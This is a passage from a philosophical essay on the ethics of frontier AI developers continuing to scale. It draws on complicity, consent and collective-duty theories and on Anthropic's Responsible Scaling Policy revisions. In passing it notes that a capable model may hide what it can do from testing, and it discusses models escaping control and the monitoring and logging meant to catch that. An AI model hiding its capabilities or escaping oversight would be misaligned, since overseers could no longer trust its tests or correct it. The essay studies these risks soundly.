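Still, a rule of ignoring every risk below some cut-off runs into the problem of Parfit's engineers. A company could split a 2% risk into about 20,000 decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and ignore all of them. Häggström's hesitation seems reasonable for an isolated risk of that size, but it doesn't help a developer whose leaders estimate the risk in whole percentage points. Häggström reports that Amodei put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent in 2023. One company's part of that risk may be far smaller, since the figure covers AI as a whole, but these are not the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's Wager suspicious.

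### How risks add up over many releases

Häggström reports that in 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and gave his own as 2%. Aaronson reasons that many other things threaten humanity, and advanced AI might save us from them. Häggström declines to name his own figure, saying only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages.

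He warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release has a probability *p* of causing extinction, given that the earlier ones did not, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% per release, that chance is about 82% after ten releases and first falls below half after 35, to 49.3%. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, the risk from each could be no more than about 0.06%, or roughly 1 in 1,700. Since several companies release models, no single developer can treat the whole 2% as its own allowance.

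The condition that earlier releases did not cause extinction affects how much risk later ones add. If the danger comes from one hidden flaw in how all companies train their models, each safe release is some evidence that the flaw doesn't exist, and later releases may add less than 2%. If each model is much more capable than the last, later releases may add more. The figure of 35 is not a forecast but an illustration of how quickly repetition can make a tolerable risk intolerable.

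### When the reason is strong enough

Expected harm gives a developer a reason to hold back. Whether that reason amounts to an obligation depends on how much the developer would have to sacrifice. The threshold argument is meant to answer Budolfson's point about the futility of restraint, but not his point about the sacrifice it requires.

The case is fairly easy to make for small emitters. Schwenkenbecher (2012), in *Is there an obligation to reduce one's individual carbon footprint?*, describes a commuter called Paula who could cycle to work but drives when she feels lazy, emitting about 0.01 tonnes of carbon dioxide each time. On Broome's figures, each drive shortens other people's lives by about two and a half minutes in total and does just under two dollars' worth of damage. This harm is small, but Paula has only a weak reason to cause it. Schwenkenbecher rejects the objection that a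 greener life demands too much of people for too small a gain, which rests on the principle that we can't have a duty to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance.

Broome thinks that very few rich people have any excuse for their emissions, because a tonne does far more harm than it costs to avoid. His example is carbon offsets, which are payments to somebody else to reduce emissions. In the 2023 essay, he puts the price of reliable offsets at about $10 a tonne, compared with the $185 of harm that a tonne does.

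Cullity is less sure that comparing harm and cost settles the matter. Offsetting his own emissions would cost about $500 a year, which seems a poor excuse for leaving others exposed to an expected harm of a quarter of a death. But he thinks it also matters how far the agent would be responsible for the harm. If your noise helps to provoke a violent man into an assault, most of the responsibility is his, and this affects how much we can ask you to give up to keep quiet. Cullity thinks emitters have similar excuses. They add very slightly to a threat that already exists, the people at risk know about it and can prepare, governments could remove it but haven't, and poverty strongly affects who suffers. He therefore finds the case against a single emitter inconclusive when it rests on that person's own expected harm.

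Most of these excuses apply poorly to a frontier developer. It may be creating a new threat, and people can't easily prepare for a danger that nobody has seen before. If a criminal uses its model to make a pathogen, the criminal is the main wrongdoer, rather like the violent man, but if the model itself escapes control, there is no such person to blame. Cullity also holds that more responsibility for one party need not mean less for another. And he thinks that when the expected harm is large enough and the burden of preventing it is small enough, a person may have to prevent it even without being responsible for it.

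But a developer may give up a great deal by holding back, and patients may lose out too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-month delay would make the model safe but would also hold up medicines that would have saved a million lives. If we count only people alive today and weigh every life equally, the delay is worthwhile when the model's added risk of extinction is above a million in eight billion, or 1 in 8,000. A one-in-a-million risk is too small to justify the delay, while a 2% risk is 160 times the threshold. So a risk that is more than enough to forbid a joyride may not be enough to forbid a valuable model.

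A developer has to be careful about what it counts as a loss from pausing. Aaronson's hope that AI will save us from other dangers bears on whether to build it at all, whereas a company that paused would lose only the benefits of having it sooner. If rivals would produce the same medicines anyway, the pause doesn't deprive the world of them. A company can't claim that others would replace all the risk from its model and none of the benefit, unless it can explain the difference. If a pause would raise the risk by holding back safety research, that belongs in the estimate of the risk, and also listing it as a loss would count it twice. Lost revenue is a real cost to employees and investors, but like Cullity's $500 it is hard to offer as an excuse to people whose lives are at stake.

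Adding up lives also implies that a company could make up for a risk of extinction by giving to charity. In *The focus on emissions*, Broome points out that charities can save a life from malaria for $5,000 or less, so giving them $10 adds more than 500 hours of life, while spending it on carbon offsets adds four. He concludes that, under utilitarianism, people should generally help in such ways before cutting their emissions. At $5,000 a life, a company could balance the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction by giving $40 million. Most people would not think that the gift entitled the company to take the risk. Broome notes that utilitarianism permits harming some people for a greater benefit to others, while the common principle that we should not harm others is a separate reason for restraint. A developer that accepts this principle needs benefits well above the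 break-even point, though the principle alone doesn't determine how far above.

The developer also has to make these comparisons without knowing the risk. Häggström thinks companies have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small, and that their tests can't show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a capable model may hide what it can do, and the company has to run the model to test it. If he is right, a developer can't excuse itself with its own low estimate. Even a low estimate can create an obligation. Suppose the developer's leaders believe that releasing a model now would add a 0.1% risk of extinction, and that six months' work would remove that risk. On the same count of lives, to justify releasing it now they would need to show that waiting would lead to eight million deaths, about a quarter of all deaths worldwide in half a year.

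## The case that taking part is wrong even if it changes nothing

Suppose the replacement argument is sound, and the total risk would stay the same if one developer stopped. The argument from expected harm then gives that developer no reason to stop. Some philosophers think the developer could still be obliged to stop, because it can be wrong to join in a harmful activity or to expose people to danger without their consent.

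### The sixth person at the car

Skjerve and Lavik begin with Sinnott-Armstrong's own exception to the difference principle. In his example, a sixth person joins five others who are already pushing a car and its trapped passenger off a cliff. Sinnott-Armstrong counts the sixth person as a cause of the passenger's death because he intends it and his conduct is unusual.

Skjerve and Lavik test this explanation by changing the story. In their new version, the sixth person has no wish to kill anyone. He sees that the passenger is doomed, doesn't care either way, and pushes because he finds it amusing. His conduct is hardly any better. They also imagine Arthur, who hates humanity and runs a large petrol engine in his backyard for an hour every Sunday to damage the climate. Arthur's act is intentional and unusual, but it would be absurd to say that he causes climate change while a joyrider who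 emits the same amount does not. Conduct also doesn't seem innocent just because it is common, since support for slavery was once common.

These variations undermine intention and unusualness as tests of what counts as a cause. But they are awkward for Skjerve and Lavik, who class the car as an overkill case and say they take no view on obligations in such cases, yet evidently think the sixth person has an obligation.

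### The pharmacist

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested two more features that might make an act wrong even if it changes nothing: joining a conspiracy and "direct energy transfer", such as the force of a push. So Skjerve and Lavik looked for a wrong act with none of the four features.

In their example, you are a pharmacist, and Walter and Jesse want to buy all your packets of the nasal spray Sudafed. You know chemistry and Jesse looks unkempt, so you believe they are going from shop to shop collecting ingredients for methamphetamine. If you refuse, they will probably go to the next drugstore. You sell them the packets anyway, perhaps because you don't want to lose the sale.

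As a pharmacist, you sell nasal spray as part of your ordinary work. You don't intend anyone to make the drug, you have no plan with the buyers, and you have no reason to think your sale changes the outcome. Skjerve and Lavik think you have a duty to refuse the sale. If they are right, the difference principle is false even with its exceptions. For readers who think the harm isn't serious enough, they substitute a customer who seems to be collecting enough tranquilizers to kill himself.

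Their verdict on the pharmacist seems right, but the case less clearly resembles driving. They treat both as threshold cases, in which many legal, uncoordinated acts together do grave harm that nobody intends, and people know it would help if enough of them refrained. By their own definition, though, an agent in a threshold case has no strong reason to think the harm inevitable. The pharmacist has at least some reason to think so, which brings the case closer to overkill. This weakens the comparison with driving but strengthens the one with AI, because "they would only go next door" is the replacement argument.

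Unlike the driver, the pharmacist also helps particular people do something he suspects is criminal. Skjerve and Lavik warn against inventing criteria just to separate driving from their example, but this difference has independent support, because law and ordinary morality treat helping a suspected criminal as a wrong of its own. Skjerve and Lavik themselves note that Norwegian law might make the pharmacist criminally complicit. A developer resembles the pharmacist when it sells access to a customer it suspects of building a weapon. If the danger is instead that the model will escape control, the developer is more like the person making the drug.

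### From some cases to all of them

Skjerve and Lavik then argue that some cases with the features of joyguzzling clearly involve an obligation and none clearly lacks one, so we can assume an obligation in all of them. They set aside Sinnott-Armstrong's noisy airport because nobody there has asked for quiet and little is at stake. If signs every 20 feet asked people to keep their voices down, or if paramedics treating injured passengers couldn't hear one another, it would be wrong to keep talking.

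The lack of a counterexample is weak support for a general rule, and their paper contains a possible counterexample. They write that voting "can only be justified as a heteronomous moral obligation". But staying at home on election day has most of the features on their list. It is legal and uncoordinated, few who do it intend the bad government that mass abstention could bring, and people constantly urge one another to vote. Yet on their view there is no autonomous obligation to vote. They could reply that their rule covers only acts, and staying at home is an omission. They would then have to explain why that difference matters when neither affects the result.

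So a developer can't clear itself of wrongdoing merely by showing that its scaling makes no difference, but its critics still have to show that scaling is more like selling the Sudafed than like not voting. Scaling is an act rather than an omission, and the stakes are grave. But nearly everyone agrees that less methamphetamine would be good, and there is no such agreement about less AI.

### Sharing in what a group does

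The cases of the car and the pharmacist suggest that complicity, or sharing in a wrong that others commit, can itself be wrong. The philosopher Christopher Kutz has a theory of why, and in *Complicitous Accountability* (2000) he holds everyone who took part in the bombing of Dresden accountable for the firestorm. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, imagines an airman who says that he belonged to a group that killed 35,000 civilians, but that he had no effect on the number killed and so doesn't care what happened. Even if the airman is right that he had no effect, something is wrong with his attitude.

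Kutz's Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, makes people accountable for harm they do together "independently of the actual difference I make". Each person is connected to the harm by a *participatory intention*, an intention to do one's part in something the group does. If you buy the cheese for a picnic and your friend buys the wine, each purchase makes sense as part of the picnic.

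Accountability isn't quite the same as obligation. Levine thinks that nobody should accuse the individual airmen of homicide, but that they owe regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps support for peace. If an act will leave you owing regret, you probably have a reason not to do it, though not necessarily a sufficient one.

A bigger difficulty is that Kutz's principle applies to those who intend to do their part in a joint project, as the crews of a bomber fleet do when they set out to destroy a city. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to beat each other, and neither seems to intend to do its part in a joint project of scaling. Lawson (2013) would extend the principle to people who *knowingly* participate in a collective harm, which fits rival developers better. But the extended principle also seems to include ordinary drivers and perhaps everyone who pays for a chatbot. The natural way to distinguish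 a developer from its customers is by how much it contributes, but then the argument depends again on how much difference each agent makes, which the principle was meant to avoid.

The legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that accomplices always contribute causally to a wrong, through what the main wrongdoer does. Their contribution doesn't have to be necessary, though. If you lend a burglar tools and he uses them, you have helped him even if he would have got in without them. If he never uses them, you have only tried to help. On this view, the pharmacist is complicit once his Sudafed goes into the drug. A developer may be complicit in a rival's dangerous model if the rival used its methods, but not merely because both were scaling at the same time.

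### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky (2016, *Featured Philosop-her*) also separates contributing from making a difference. She argues that an act can help bring about an outcome even if it makes no difference to that outcome, as long as the act isn't superfluous.

In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo explains this with a case from Parfit. Ten thousand wounded people lie in the desert, desperately thirsty, and ten thousand others each have a pint of water they could pour into a cart for the wounded to share. One pint gives each wounded person about a drop more, too little to notice. Nefsky thinks you still have a reason to pour in your pint, since it could be part of what relieves their suffering, and they might go on suffering partly because too few people poured.

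By contrast, suppose a parking meter is paid up until six, when parking becomes free, and you add more money. The police see a time past six on the meter and don't give you a ticket. Your money played a part in this, but it was superfluous, because even without it there was no chance of a ticket for unpaid parking.

By this test, a developer's restraint could help if the industry might slow down enough to be safe, but might also fail to because too few companies held back. If rivals are certain to carry on at a dangerous pace, restraint can't help, and Nefsky's account gives the developer no reason to hold back. Her account therefore answers the replacement argument only when the developer doesn't know what its rivals will do.

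Fanciullo doubts that the possibility of helping gives us a reason. He keeps the wounded people but replaces the other 9,999 people who have water with a machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding your pint now seems pointless, although Nefsky's conditions appear to hold. A defender of Nefsky could say that her conditions require *acts* of pouring, and machines don't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 one-pint machines, each as likely to pour as the person it replaced. It would be strange if your reason to pour disappeared just because the others were machines.

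His single machine is a fair model of a small developer in an industry where one leader's decision determines how dangerous things get. But if several companies of similar size are racing, one company's pause would be a large part of the total restraint, not an unnoticeable drop. Critics could then argue that the company should pause because doing so might make a difference. Nefsky's account also doesn't settle how strong the reason to help is, which matters if holding back means giving up valuable medicines.

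### Risk without consent

Another objection to AI developers is that they endanger people without their consent. This objection applies whether or not a developer belongs to a group or increases the total risk. A rival's willingness to impose the same risk doesn't mean those people have consented, just as Budolfson's thief isn't excused by another thief who would have taken the goods.

Häggström considers applying informed consent, the usual standard in medicine, to a decision like Altman's about GPT-5. He thinks it fits large engineering projects badly. If everyone affected could veto a project, hardly any project that affects many people could go ahead, and technological progress would stop. Without a veto, people can't opt out, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that this is no longer informed consent. Häggström thinks the closest parallel is geoengineering, which could also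 affect almost everyone on the planet.

He asks for democratic consent instead. This would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and well-informed voters. In August 2025 he wrote that we had none of this. He thinks going ahead without such consent looks like an injustice even if the companies' plans succeed, because those plans would transform work and much of the rest of society.

Elections avoid giving every individual a veto, but American voters can't consent on behalf of people in Kenya, who would be just as exposed if an AI system escaped control. A company can't hold an election, but it can act alone by waiting for public authorization, or at least by no longer opposing laws that would give the public a say. Consent can only be required above some level of risk, since everyone who drives to work imposes a tiny risk on strangers. But if a company's leaders believe their project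 carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, it is hard to see how the project could fall below that level.

### Saunders's rules for a race

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than people, and then resigned. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he proposed eight principles for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly most things a human can. He wanted rules that would still work if the people following them were biased or misinformed. He defines a company as racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad for others and justifies it by saying that the world is better off if it wins. Under this definition, a company can be racing even if it doesn't make anyone else go faster.

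Several of his principles are about how to race responsibly. A company should:

- write down in advance what would make it stop, and have a plan for stopping;
- keep checking how close its rivals really are;
- weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing;
- seriously try alternatives such as negotiation.

His first principle is to seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and at minimum to involve people without a conflict of interest. This is a weaker requirement than Häggström's democratic consent, but a company could start meeting it immediately.

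His second principle forbids imposing significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". Benefits 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, but benefits ten times the costs might be, if the company is confident that its estimates aren't wrong by a factor of ten. Independent reviewers should check the company's reasoning for bias.

One objection is that this margin would shut out honest companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company expects its models to add one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe and its safety research to remove five. Taking part would lower the total risk by four points, but the risk it removes is only five times the risk it adds, so a tenfold margin would keep the company out. A less honest rival could claim a ratio of twenty to one and continue.

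The margin protects against optimistic mistakes, which matter more when several companies decide separately. Suppose five companies are considering similar harmful projects, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of misjudging its own as slightly beneficial. If companies go ahead whenever they expect a slight benefit, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A large margin would prevent this if all five applied it, but if only one did, the other four could still make the mistake. So a tenfold margin is easier to defend as a rule for the whole industry than as an obligation on one company. For a company acting alone, a smaller margin with real outside review seems more reasonable. Saunders offers the figure of ten tentatively.

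### May Anthropic build what others should not?

In 2025, users of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, argued about whether Anthropic is justified in building frontier models. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin had urged the company's employees to stop deferring to Amodei on politics and denied that getting Anthropic to the frontier was good for the world.

Two commenters, Ben and Neel, disagreed about whether the danger from other companies changes what Anthropic may do. Ben thought building a "doomsday machine" is wrong in the same way as murder. He argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. Neel replied that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a dying patient because it lowers the patient's overall chance of death. Ben answered that the surgeon needs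 the patient's consent.

Neel then turned to nuclear weapons. He favours mutual disarmament, but he doesn't think a country should disarm alone. Ben wasn't sure. He thought disarming alone might be right if nuclear winter seriously threatened humanity's existence, and that a country should at least campaign openly for everyone to disarm.

Another commenter in the thread points out that nuclear weapons involve different incentives. A country wants them to deter an armed adversary from wiping it out, and once both sides have them, neither wants to use them. This difference seems to hold for loss of control, because owning a second powerful model doesn't deter the first from escaping. The nuclear comparison works better for misuse, where one company's model might help defend against attacks that another's makes possible. Even then, it supports building enough for defence rather than trying to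 stay ahead.

Ben conceded that building such a system might be only "morally murky" if the company loudly told everyone to shut its industry down and lobbied seriously for that. Anthropic's calls in 2026 to slow the pace of progress don't go that far, since Amodei describes stopping as infeasible and undesirable. Neel was defending the general idea of joining an industry to make it safer, not everything Anthropic has done.

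### Taking part to reduce the harm

One commenter imagined an Anthropic employee who puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does. The reply was that the effect of taking part also depends on whether Anthropic gets there first and whether the others then stop. Suppose taking part gives Anthropic a one-in-three chance of being first, and only the first AGI matters. The overall risk then falls from 30% to 25%. But if the extra competition makes rivals hastier and raises the risk from their AGI above 37.5%, the overall risk rises above 30%.

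Even if taking part makes things better, on Ben's view the company still breaks a rule it has no right to break. Gardner leaves more room for a justification. He discusses an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. The dealer has to justify his own sales, and he can do so by pointing to the sales by others that they prevent only if he sells *in order to* prevent them. A dealer who is in it for the money can't use this defence, even if he is right about how many sales he prevents. It also matters how much arms dealing there would be with and without his sales, and how bad it would be.

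Gardner's approach seems better than an absolute rule. Suppose someone joins the people pushing the car because he hopes to reach the handbrake. His aim can justify standing among them, and even pushing a little if they would otherwise make him leave, but not pushing harder than he needs to. Anthropic would say that staying at the frontier is how it reaches the handbrake, but it then has to explain how much scaling this requires.

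A company's motives are mixed and hard for outsiders to judge, but Saunders's idea of writing down conditions for stopping would give them some evidence. If a company is racing only to make the race safer, it can say in advance what would show that it was failing. Amodei's statement that "we would stop" depends on Anthropic coming to believe that AI can't be built safely, so it doesn't cover the case where AI can be built safely but Anthropic's presence makes the race more dangerous.

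### The engineer

Kutz's principle fits an employee better than it fits a company among its rivals, because colleagues share an aim. Pauer-Studer describes two of his examples. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe some of them go into land mines. In the other, Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university lab funded by the US Defense Department, on technology likely to end up in weapons. She says, "I only work in the lab." Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she can't disown that project.

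Pauer-Studer thinks this relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She asks instead whether a person's account of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution the job depends on. By that test, "I only work on safety" is a good answer from someone whose findings can delay a release, but a much less convincing one from someone whose work mainly gets the next model ready to sell.

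An ordinary engineer is probably easier to replace than a frontier company, since many people can do the job and only a few companies can train frontier models. If the difference principle is right, the engineer has the better excuse. But this isn't true of everyone. One commenter in Samin's thread, who had chosen not to advance AI capabilities about ten years earlier, guessed that just asking good questions at OpenAI's lunch table might have sped the company up by 2%. Another thought that breakthroughs often came from a few people pursuing an unpopular idea, and such a person may be harder to replace than some companies.

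If complicity doesn't depend on making a difference, being replaceable excuses neither the engineer nor the company. And even if it excuses each engineer, the company can't borrow the excuse, because it decides what all of them work on. (Employees acting together would also be much harder to replace.)

Leaving can be expensive for employees. Saunders reports that OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' vested shares, worth millions of dollars, if they criticized the company. OpenAI took steps to undo this after the agreements became public. The company may also lose people who argue for caution. Saunders and several colleagues had argued against releasing models at the highest level of risk in OpenAI's safety framework, and he writes that many or all of them later left.

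He still thinks leaving is the safest default for employees who are kept uninformed or who see bad decisions go uncorrected. This seems right for someone who has lost any influence over the company's decisions. An employee who can still change them may be justified in staying, but only if she stays to prevent the harm and not mainly for the salary, which is the same condition that applies to Gardner's arms dealer.

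## The case that the duty is shared and each developer owes its part in an agreement

On this view, frontier developers share a duty to limit the danger of the race to scale, and each owes its part in an agreement that would bind them all. A developer can have this duty even if stopping alone would achieve nothing. It could meet the duty without pausing, at least for a while, but refusing to negotiate could be enough to violate it.

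### Johnson on the commons

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who share a pasture and ruin it by each adding more cows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten herders, and that an extra cow earns its owner $10 but does $15 of damage, spread evenly over all ten. If only one herder adds a cow, that herder gains $8.50. But if all ten add a cow, each earns $10 and bears $15 of damage, for a loss of $5.

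In *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003), the philosopher Baylor Johnson argues that if the point of restraint is to save a shared pasture, a herder should work for an agreement that limits everyone's use, with enough enforcement for the herders to trust one another. Once there is such an agreement, he has to keep to it. Johnson thinks it is a mistake for the herder to cut his herd beforehand to a size the pasture could sustain if everyone else did the same, because he would be behaving as if the agreement already existed. His neighbours' cows would eat whatever grass he spared, so he would become poorer and the pasture would still fail.

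This view resembles Sinnott-Armstrong's, that a driver should campaign for better laws but may still drive for pleasure in the meantime. It is also more demanding for a company than Budolfson's permission not to be a "sucker", because on this view a herder who only waits for the others to cooperate fails in his duty.

Marion Hourdequin replied to Johnson in *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations* (2010) that people notice and respond to what others do, and that someone who campaigns for limits while ignoring them lacks integrity. Both points seem stronger for a frontier developer than for a herder, because the developer's rivals watch it closely.

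Risk also differs somewhat from the grass in a shared pasture, because when one company stops, a rival cancels the safety gained only if the rival's own project becomes more dangerous by the same amount. Johnson's argument therefore depends on the replacement argument, and is only as strong as the evidence that rivals would add back the risk the company removed.

### Can a set of rivals have an obligation?

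The claim that "the developers ought to limit the risk" is odd if nobody can make decisions for them as a group. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a board, but they have no joint board that decides for both.

In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held imagines strangers in a subway carriage who watch one passenger attack another and could easily restrain the attacker together. She thinks we can hold them responsible for failing to, because it is obvious what they should do. If passers-by find a man trapped under rubble and disagree about how to free him, it is harder to blame them for not using one particular method, but we can still blame them for not organising themselves to choose one.

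AI developers are more like the people at the rubble. They may agree that a catastrophe would be terrible but disagree about which tests matter, how much to slow down, and whether a powerful model or losing to China would be the greater danger.

In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), Stephanie Collins argues that only an agent can have a duty to act, so a group can have one only if it has enough structure to make decisions. A set of rivals lacks that structure, but each member may have a *collectivization duty*, a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once formed, the group acquires the duty to deal with the problem.

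Suppose a swimmer is drowning and the only boat takes four people to launch. The strangers on the beach are not yet a group that can decide to launch it. You still have to shout, run to the boat and take an oar if somebody hands you one, but nobody expects you to push the boat alone. If only two others respond, you have to look for a different plan.

For a developer, the equivalent steps might include proposing terms, letting inspectors in, and asking the government for permission to negotiate where competition law restricts it. On Collins's account, a company can fail in these duties whatever its rivals do. In Skjerve and Lavik's terms, a collectivization duty is therefore an *autonomous* obligation to organise rather than to hold back. Even if a developer's duty to limit scaling is "only collective", it may still have duties of its own.

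Gunnar Björnsson thinks that people can share an obligation without forming a group agent. *Essentially Shared Obligations* (2014) argues, roughly, that one or more agents ought to bring something about if caring as they should about what is at stake would lead them, in the normal way, to do so. Suppose three neighbours each pour solvent into a lake, and any two doses are enough to kill the fish. Each can truthfully say that the fish would have died even without his dose. But if all three had cared enough about the fish, they would have kept their solvent out of the lake and the fish would have lived. So they share an obligation to spare the fish, even if they have never met.

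This explains well what is wrong when several companies excuse themselves by pointing at one another, but caring may not be enough to make them stop. The neighbours lose almost nothing by keeping their solvent, whereas a company whose leaders care deeply about catastrophe may go on scaling because they fear that a rival's leaders don't. Two companies that both care could still race each other, and to stop they would also need some way to find out that the other cares.

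Anne Schwenkenbecher takes a position between these two in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021). She thinks individuals can hold an obligation jointly without becoming a single agent, if they have reason to believe that they can best deal with the problem together and can work out parts that fit. Each person does this by asking first what "we" should do, and then which part of that is theirs.

Suppose two developers must each choose safety standard A or B. If both choose A, the risk of catastrophe falls by ten percentage points. If both choose B, it falls by one, and if they choose differently, it doesn't fall. A developer that asks only how best to respond to the other will conclude that it should match the other's choice, which doesn't tell it which standard to choose. But if it asks what the two of them should do together, it will conclude that both should choose A, because that reduces the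 risk most.

Scaling is a harder case, because one company may profit by continuing to scale while the other holds back. By reasoning as "we", the companies can identify the best joint plan, but this doesn't give either confidence that the other will follow it. Schwenkenbecher's theory seems to fit researchers who want to agree on common tests better than it fits executives who suspect each other of cheating.

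These philosophers disagree about whether the industry as a whole can fail in a duty, but they agree on much of what each company should do. Collins's account seems the most useful for AI, because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other or to know the solution already. Its weakness is that a company can keep "taking steps" forever.

### What to do in the meantime

Suppose an agreement would take two years to negotiate, and a company will finish a dangerous model in one. It would be strange if the company could meet its duty by attending the talks, since their purpose is to prevent harm and an agreement reached after the harm can't do that. This supports a mixed view, on which a developer always has a duty to work towards an agreement, and must also hold back in the meantime if its own project would soon add a serious risk.

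Elizabeth Cripps distinguishes three such duties in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013). A *promotional* duty is to help bring about collective action. A *mimicking* duty is to do now what a fair collective scheme would require of you, and a *direct* duty is to reduce the harm or help its victims yourself. She gives priority to promotional duties.

A developer's restraint before an agreement exists is better understood as a direct duty than as mimicking an agreement. To mimic one, the company would have to guess its fair share of the slowdown. On the mixed view, it instead asks how dangerous its own next model is, which may lead it to withhold one model or delay one training run while its other work continues.

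Holding back could make an agreement less likely, and the mixed view has to account for that. A company that has stopped may lose its influence, and it can no longer offer to stop in exchange for others stopping. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agreement would lower the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points, and that by staying in the race a company raises the chance of reaching one from 20% to 30%. Staying in then lowers the expected risk by 0.4 points. If the company's project adds 0.05 points of risk every month, the added risk cancels that benefit after eight months. So the hope of an agreement can justify some scaling, but not an unlimited amount, and it justifies none if the company could pause and be just as influential.

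### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented attempt by a developer to separate what it will do alone from what it will do if others join in. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), still called it "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

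According to GovAI, the policy set out what Anthropic called AI Safety Levels, which paired each level of capability with the protections it would require. If a model was about to reach the next level before that level's protections were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic lowered them, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

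So the promise was already conditional before 2026, although the condition was in a footnote. Johnson might accept such a condition, since it came with a duty to seek common rules.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this promise with separate lists of plans for the company and recommendations for the industry.

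The lists are closest for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections and expects to meet the industry standard as well. The lists are furthest apart for models that could automate or dramatically speed up research, including AI research itself. Here Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI check the logs, run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and publish what it finds. The industry standard is a strong argument that even a user backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The argument must also cover insiders, including the chief executive, and harm that the model might cause on its own.

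The two lists therefore differ in more than difficulty. At this level, Anthropic's plans mostly describe what it will do, while its recommendations specify how safe the result must be. A company could carry out all the plans and still not know whether it had met the recommendations.

GovAI also points out that Anthropic's old policy began with strong protections, which the company could lower if its competitors didn't have similar ones. The new policy begins with weaker protections for future models, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place.

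Anthropic had another reason for the change besides the collective action problem. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive protections or even a pause. The company's own log of changes offers some support for this. Two weeks before the new version, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. An incentive to decide one way is dangerous when the evidence is that unclear.

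### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix sets out the commitments that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Would it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
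| Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Matching or exceeding those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, as needed, until it does so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
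| None of these | No specific commitment to delay | At its own discretion |

The last row describes a likely situation, in which Anthropic is not clearly ahead and at least one close competitor is careless. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment to match the others. If four rivals are about to build highly capable models, and each independently has a 70% chance of showing that it has contained the risk, the chance that all four can is only 24%.

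Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead also lasts only while that lead is significant. If Anthropic is six months ahead and stops, its rivals catch up, so it could expect to delay for less than six months, even if making the model safe would take two years.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, in April, it clarified that it remained free to pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in such cases, which is less permissive in tone but doesn't commit the company to pausing. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Version 3.3 mainly redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

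Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, again changed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic now considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration seems likely. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a shortage of chips halved it, progress would look normal, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. Version 3.4 seems to be the latest version as of December 2026.

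### How the lists fit the two kinds of obligation

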